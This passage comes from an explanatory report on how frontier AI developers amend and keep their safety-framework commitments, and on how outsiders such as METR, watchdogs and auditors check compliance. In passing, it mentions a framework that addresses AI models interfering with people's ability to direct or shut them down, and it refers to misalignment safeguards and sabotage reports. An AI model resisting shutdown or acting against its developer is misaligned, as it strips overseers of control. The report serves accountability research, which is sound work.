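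Anthropic also had trouble measuring risk. It had expected tests to show clearly when a model crossed a danger threshold. But its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, and it could not show that the risk was high. Even a large laboratory trial gave ambiguous results. Karnofsky argues that a pause based on such evidence would mostly look like a false alarm.

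Williams and Freund add that the old policy discouraged the company from recognizing danger. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, so staff assessing the risk were under pressure to conclude that it hadn't. A policy without that penalty might produce more honest assessments. Supporters of safe harbors make the same argument about incident reports.

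Critics can still object that a company can avoid reporting a departure by amending its commitment first. Suppose a company promises in January to stop training if its models reach a certain level before a certain safeguard is ready. By June, it expects to reach that level in September and knows the safeguard won't be ready. If it leaves the promise unchanged and keeps training, it will have a serious departure to report. If it amends the promise in July, it can train the same model in September with the same safeguards, and a record that lists only violations would show none.

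Version 3 fits part of this pattern, because Anthropic changed a promise that it expected to find very hard to keep. Karnofsky writes that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching, within two years, capabilities that would have required protection against state-backed attackers. He saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without pausing, possibly for years, or doing something with a similar effect.

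The timing also looks suspicious. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Crossing the threshold would have required the company to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risks of misaligned models. Two weeks later, version 3 replaced the threshold with a higher one and dropped the commitment to make that case. Karnofsky says he had pushed for the rewrite for about a year, so the timing may mean little. Anthropic also still published a sabotage report for Opus 4.6, which covered some of the same material.

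Anthropic announced the amendment, gave its reasons, and made the change before the strictest requirements applied. Karnofsky points out that the policy had long allowed the company to loosen its commitments if competitors did not match them. The first version allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", and the second also allowed it when a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. He accepts that people could easily get the impression that the company had bound itself to pause, and says that Anthropic was responsible for it.

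Williams and Freund disliked version 3 at first, mainly because of the pause, but became more positive after studying it. They would rather have an honest policy than a promise the company would not keep. They still worry that other developers will cite the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies, without adding anything like the Risk Reports. They also think Anthropic could have made more unconditional promises with little downside, such as requiring board approval to release models above a certain capability level.

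Thezvi objects less to this one amendment than to the habit of rewriting thresholds. He expects that when a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, any frontier developer will change the threshold or find a way around it. He accepts that companies must sometimes relax their rules, since otherwise they would never dare to write strict ones. But he wants them to bear some real burden first, especially when a model is waiting for release.

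Anthropic revised its new threshold for automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July. The July version clarifies that the threshold is not crossed if AI is greatly speeding up research but overall progress stays constant or slows for other reasons. Anthropic says it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which has been hard to define. That explanation is plausible, but a company can weaken a commitment by changing the threshold that triggers it, even if the promised action stays the same.

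To remedy this, companies could keep measuring themselves against the old text for a year after any major amendment. They could follow the new policy, but would have to publish each case in which the old one would have required something else. This would have let readers see whether version 3 changed Anthropic's actions as well as its promises.

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This complicates the criticism, because the company was evidently willing to bear some commercial cost without a binding promise to do so. But the old policy also covered pausing training, which a pause in releases does not require. And if the company restarts releases before its safeguards have caught up, it may break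 no written commitment. Anthropic's chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the risk of losing control depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back, and Version 3 relies mostly on the company's willingness to do so.

### Changes at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI

OpenAI made its commitments depend on competitors' conduct ten months before Anthropic did so in version 3 of its policy. OpenAI's April 2025 framework says the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's. If it honours those conditions, any use of the clause would leave a public record of an approved exception.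 The same revision removed persuasion from the risk categories the framework tracks, and OpenAI announced that change.

The third version of Google DeepMind's safety framework, published in September 2025, mostly added to the previous one. It introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation, addressed the risk that models might interfere with people's ability to direct or shut them down, and extended the company's safety reviews to some large internal deployments. The newsletter Obsolete reports that earlier that year the company took weeks to publish a safety report for its flagship model, and that the first version of the report had little detail.

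xAI missed a deadline for the framework itself. It published a draft in February 2025 and said a revised version would follow within three months, but the revision did not appear until August. Its June 2026 framework then dropped the sentence that promised protection from retaliation to employees who reported departures. SB 53 already bans some retaliation, so xAI could argue that the deletion changed little and was not material. If it was material, the company owed the public a justification within 30 days. Like most questions about a framework, this is one that the company gets to answer first.

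## How outsiders check whether commitments were kept

Outsiders can dispute a company's account of its conduct, but what they can establish depends on their access to information. Some researchers work only from published documents, while METR evaluators spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data in 2026.

### Scoring what companies publish

In 2023 leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test models before release and protect their weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked what the 16 signatories had done to keep them by the end of 2024. The paper divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the original wording. For example, the commitment on societal risks became four indicators, including whether a company advances AI safety research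 and whether it takes steps to protect children. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own public documents showed it had met. Leaks, press reports and outside analyses didn't count.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%, though it had signed only in July 2024. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

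The 11 companies that scored zero for securing their weights may still have protected them, because a zero means only that the researchers found no adequate disclosure. A company may keep its defences secret because a description would help thieves, and apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish any evidence. A score can also be too high, since a company may publish a sound policy that its staff ignore. Wang and colleagues want future commitments to specify what evidence would show that a company had kept them. They suggest, for instance, that companies report what they have done about each commitment six months after making it.

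*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored what 12 companies promised in their safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and who makes the decisions. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The benchmark is demanding for such a young field, but a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

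Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, which is how a company would normally find out that it had broken a commitment. Some commitments had also become weaker or less specific over time without a clear justification. Outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a retreat from the commitment unless the company publishes a changelog with reasons.

A high score for a framework is weak evidence that the company follows it. Suppose one company makes ten specific promises and keeps nine, while another makes two vague ones and keeps both. The second has the better compliance record, although the first has probably done much more for safety. A fair comparison would need to report how strict the promises are separately from how well each company kept them. Public documents are usually enough to judge strictness, but not compliance.

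### Allegations by watchdogs

Campaigners and journalists can sometimes show that a company departed from a commitment by comparing its promise with what it later published. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is a simple case because the dispute was mostly about dates. In July 2023, Google promised the White House that it would publish reports on "all new significant model public releases within scope", including safety evaluation results. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and published a six-page model card, a short document on the model's abilities and limits, on April 16. For the three weeks in between, the public could use one of the world's most capable models without any published safety results.

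Google's initial explanation was that the release was experimental. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organized by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing the company of also breaking the safety commitments it made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments and that the model had gone through rigorous safety checks, including tests by outsiders.

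Google's reply about testing may well be true, but the complaint was about publication. The stronger defence is that the promise set no deadline. A reader would expect the safety report to come out with the model, since people need it when they decide whether to use the model, but the text did not require that. The text also did not exempt releases labelled experimental, and a company that could exempt a model by choosing a label would not have promised much. The commitments were voluntary, so no authority could settle whether Google had kept its promise.

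The second case concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released on February 5, 2026. It was the first model OpenAI had classified as "High" in cybersecurity capability. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires such a model to have safeguards against misalignment, in case it acts against its developer's intentions, before large-scale use inside the company. Within days, The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had gone ahead without these safeguards. The group argued that this violated California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

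OpenAI didn't dispute that it had treated the model as High. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber capability came together with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests suggested that the model lacked this ability. The company said it was confident that it had complied with SB 53. The state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face break-in, but under other statutes.

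All the important evidence in this case came from OpenAI's own documents, so the dispute is about what a sentence means. OpenAI's reading makes some sense as policy, because a model that can hack but can't work alone for long is less likely to cause serious harm on its own. It fits the text less well, since the requirement for High cyber capability did not mention autonomy. The framework required the safeguards before large-scale internal use, which normally comes before release, but the public learned of OpenAI's interpretation only with the release. If OpenAI had published it before starting to use the model widely, critics could have challenged it while the decision could still be changed.

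### Third-party compliance reviews

Watchdogs can check only public documents, but in a compliance review, an outside party examines a company's internal evidence to see whether it followed its own safety framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) describes how such reviews might work and distinguishes them from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it perfectly. A company could pass a compliance review even if its framework is inadequate.

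The proposal describes three levels of ambition, which differ as follows.

| Choice | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four accounting firm | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and experts in the relevant risks |
| Access | Documents on how the company governs itself | Also internal procedures and interviews with staff | Also evidence of daily practice, and technical systems |
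| Standard | The framework as written | A short list of specific controls | A full list of specific controls |
| Publication | The fact that a review took place | The overall result, with a private summary for key stakeholders | A summary, with private details for key stakeholders |
| Effect of a failure | No delay to the company's plans | Some actions wait until the company complies in a few key areas | Some actions wait until the company complies in key areas |
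| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

A reviewer who works from the framework as written has to judge what a phrase such as "routine tests" requires. With a list of controls, the reviewer and the company settle this beforehand. For example, they could turn a promise to test every three months into a rule that consecutive tests must be completed no more than 92 days apart. Checking whether Anthropic's three-day delay broke the promise would then have taken only arithmetic. But whoever writes the list can reinterpret the promise, so the company should publish the list along with the result.

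Homewood and colleagues expect reviews to make companies follow their frameworks more closely, partly because people tend to work more carefully when they expect an audit. Employees may also tell a reviewer about problems they have not raised with senior management. Reviews would give customers, governments and competitors better evidence than the company's word. This evidence may matter most to competitors, because some companies now tie their own safeguards to what other developers do. The board and staff in other departments would also learn whether their colleagues follow the framework, which many insiders can't see for themselves.

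Outside reviewers may see information that would help someone steal a model, and their work takes up the time of managers, engineers and lawyers. Employees may say less if they know that an outsider will read it. A wrong result could damage the company's reputation or, perhaps worse, give everyone false confidence. Other industries limit the security risk by recording which files a reviewer opens and keeping sensitive documents in a supervised room. Anthropic already holds an outside certification for information security, so the idea of letting reviewers near sensitive systems is not new to the company.

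The reliability of a clean result depends largely on how much access the reviewer had. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's bioweapon filters did not run on its contractors' platforms. A minimalist review of its governance documents would have found nothing wrong, since the documents described filters and access controls. Interviews might not have helped either, because staff who believed the filters were on would have said so. A reviewer with technical access could have sent a prohibited request from a contractor's account and seen that it wasn't blocked.

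Checking only a sample of records can also miss failures. Suppose a reviewer picks 50 of a company's 1,000 access records at random and finds every one in order. The reviewer can then be about 95% confident that fewer than 6% of the records are faulty, but more than 50 could still be faulty. That may be tolerable for late paperwork, but much less so for a control where a single failure could let someone copy a model's weights. The reviewer should test that kind of control directly.

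By May 2025, Anthropic and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, had committed to commissioning compliance reviews. Neither seems to have published a completed review of its whole framework. Anthropic has since hired or hosted several outside evaluators, but they have mostly examined risks and the company's analysis of them, which is closer to an adequacy review. Illinois has gone further than California by requiring audits. Charnock and colleagues note that under Illinois's SB 315, a large frontier developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the law's section on safety frameworks.

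### METR's reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports

The most detailed outside checks so far concern Anthropic's Risk Reports. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research, where Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but not the argument for it. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey revealed little because of its small sample, the way Anthropic framed the questions and the coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no".

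Even one miscounted answer can matter in a small sample, and readers of the public report could not have noticed the mistake. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only Anthropic's evidence to go on. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests. Anthropic planned to revise the report in response.

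METR's reviews of the August report varied a good deal in depth. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact their review but removed nothing. METR had far better access for the section on automated research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic between August 12 and October 29, held about 15 interviews, and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

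This access let METR compare what Anthropic had written privately with what it had told the public. In the public report in August, Anthropic said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used the private figures to calculate that one of the company's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

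The factor of two matters because Anthropic's policy uses it as a threshold. According to the summary of the July 2026 wording in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic crosses the threshold if it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if automation by AI could plausibly explain the increase. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

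METR therefore concluded that Anthropic had understated the acceleration, but it did not show that the company had broken a commitment. The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate but omitted the company's doubt about which side of the threshold it was on. An outsider with only the public report could not have discovered that doubt.

METR's own estimates also show how hard such a crossing is to establish. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Bot Mutiny reports that the main benchmark analysis gave a factor of 1.9, but that other reasonable assumptions gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed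 that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

METR's baseline also differs slightly from the policy's. METR compared recent progress with Anthropic's record from 2024 and 2025, while the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much. For the policy's purposes, METR's ratio would be too high if Anthropic's progress was unusually slow for part of METR's baseline period, and too low if AI was already speeding up research by then. A threshold with this much uncertainty around it is a poor trigger for action unless the policy also specifies what to do when the estimate's range includes the threshold.

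### What Anthropic redacted

METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep confidential details from helping its competitors move faster. METR could tell readers that Anthropic had used its right to redact and whether the redactions affected the important findings. It also published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

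Brinsa writes that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. METR recorded the company's reasons without endorsing them, and noted that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

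Anthropic's reason for the redactions is serious. If the danger is that AI research is speeding up, publishing methods for speeding it up would make things worse. However, nearly any good evidence about acceleration would reveal something about how the company achieved it, so the same reason could justify redacting almost everything on the subject. Redaction also serves Anthropic's commercial interest. A second reviewer, either a government institute or an evaluator with no ties to METR, could help by examining the redacted material and stating publicly whether it supports METR's conclusions, without revealing any of it.

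In early November, Anthropic warned in a filing for a planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, read METR's report and the policy and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On November 10, five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. METR's work may have prompted the change, but securities lawyers would have had their own reasons to want a clear statement.

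### METR's independence and authority

Gyges (2026) doubts that METR can hold Anthropic to its commitments, arguing in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too little independence, too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic.

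Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR took no payment for the November assessment, but it used free access to Anthropic's models for much of its data analysis. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) also reports that METR staff work in Anthropic's offices with Anthropic's equipment. This is a form of operational dependence, though it is hard to avoid if the staff are to see sensitive systems safely.

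METR's record is some evidence against the harshest version of this criticism. In May it called the evidence in the February report inadequate, and Anthropic still gave it wider access from August. With that access, METR found that the August report had understated an important trend. Gyges's criticism about authority is stronger. Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank, unlike an AI company, can't remove its supervisors. Charnock and colleagues note that American law also provides for onsite inspection of nuclear plants and meat producers. For AI, they recommend that developers agree in advance to give evaluators the same access as employees who do similar work, and to explain any refusal. A contract on those terms would make it more awkward for a company to withdraw access, but it would not give the evaluator a right to stay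 after it ended.

Two and a half people can examine one question at one company for eleven weeks, but they could not also check every promise in its framework, let alone do the same at four other developers. Anthropic is working with SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and Accenture, a consulting firm. It has also talked to other organizations, including Hugging Face. More evaluators would spread the work, and each would risk less by offending the company.

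*Frontier AI Auditing (2026)* proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show readers how thorough the checking behind a result was. They range from an audit of one system over a limited time to continuous verification designed to withstand deception. Such labels would prevent a common misunderstanding, in which a company mentions an "independent review" that was only a few people reading a report, and readers assume it was much more thorough.

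### Verification in California

SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks but does not require an independent check that they do. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, warns that without mandatory outside verification, the state may be able to enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. It quotes California's expert working group, which cited the tobacco industry's history to argue that transparency alone is not enough, because companies can distort public understanding even when the evidence exists.

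The Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report, *Trust but Verify*, describes a division of labour between companies and government. Companies, which have most of the technical expertise, would design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies would then verify the companies' claims about the risks and how well the practices work. California would have to assess models and companies more rigorously, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. *Trust but Verify* also singles out three decisions that the state must make early: which companies the rules cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials sort the incident information they receive.

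The specificity of a company's commitments matters most for checking whether it kept them, because a verifier can't find a departure from a promise that could mean anything. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development, and that it is legally unclear what would count as violating a framework under SB 53. Even with excellent auditors, California could learn little from auditing commitments this vague. But if the state required detail and fined companies for every lapse, they would promise only what they were certain to deliver. A safe harbor for lapses that companies promptly document would reduce that risk.

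One argument for SB 53 is that it lets lawmakers collect evidence before deciding on stricter rules, because a government that acts too early may entrench bad policies and one that waits may leave people exposed. That is a good reason to start with modest requirements, but it also makes verification more urgent, since lawmakers who base the next law on unchecked company reports may learn mainly what companies wanted to tell them.

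### Can companies record their own departures?

The argument for trusting companies with the record is that they find lapses nobody else could. Anthropic itself disclosed that its tests were three days late in 2024 and that its filters had been off for eleven months. No outsider had noticed either lapse, and an annual outside review might have missed them. Companies can also check continuously and at far lower cost, because their staff already know the systems.

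Outsiders found most of the disputed cases. A former employee noticed that OpenAI had narrowed a testing promise in April 2025 without listing the change. The Midas Project challenged OpenAI's reading of its framework, and METR found the miscounted survey answer and the difference between Anthropic's private and public wording. The company had the information in each case, but it either read the text in its own favour or didn't notice or mention something a sceptical reader would have thought important.

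This suggests that companies are fairly good at recording plain facts about their own lapses when they choose to look, but much worse at judging what their promises required. They have little incentive to read an ambiguous promise as forbidding what they are about to do. As with incidents, the known cases leave out any lapse that a company found and concealed.

The two methods can support each other if the company keeps a running log of departures and outsiders test it. A reviewer could pick a few dozen commitments at random, check from internal evidence whether the company kept them, and see whether the log includes any lapses found. If the reviewer finds ten lapses and the log already lists nine of them, readers could put some trust in the rest of the log. If it lists only two, the company is either missing lapses or leaving them out of the log. The log should also include the company's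 interpretation of any unclear commitment, with a date, so that a reviewer can see whether the company adopted that interpretation before or after it became convenient.
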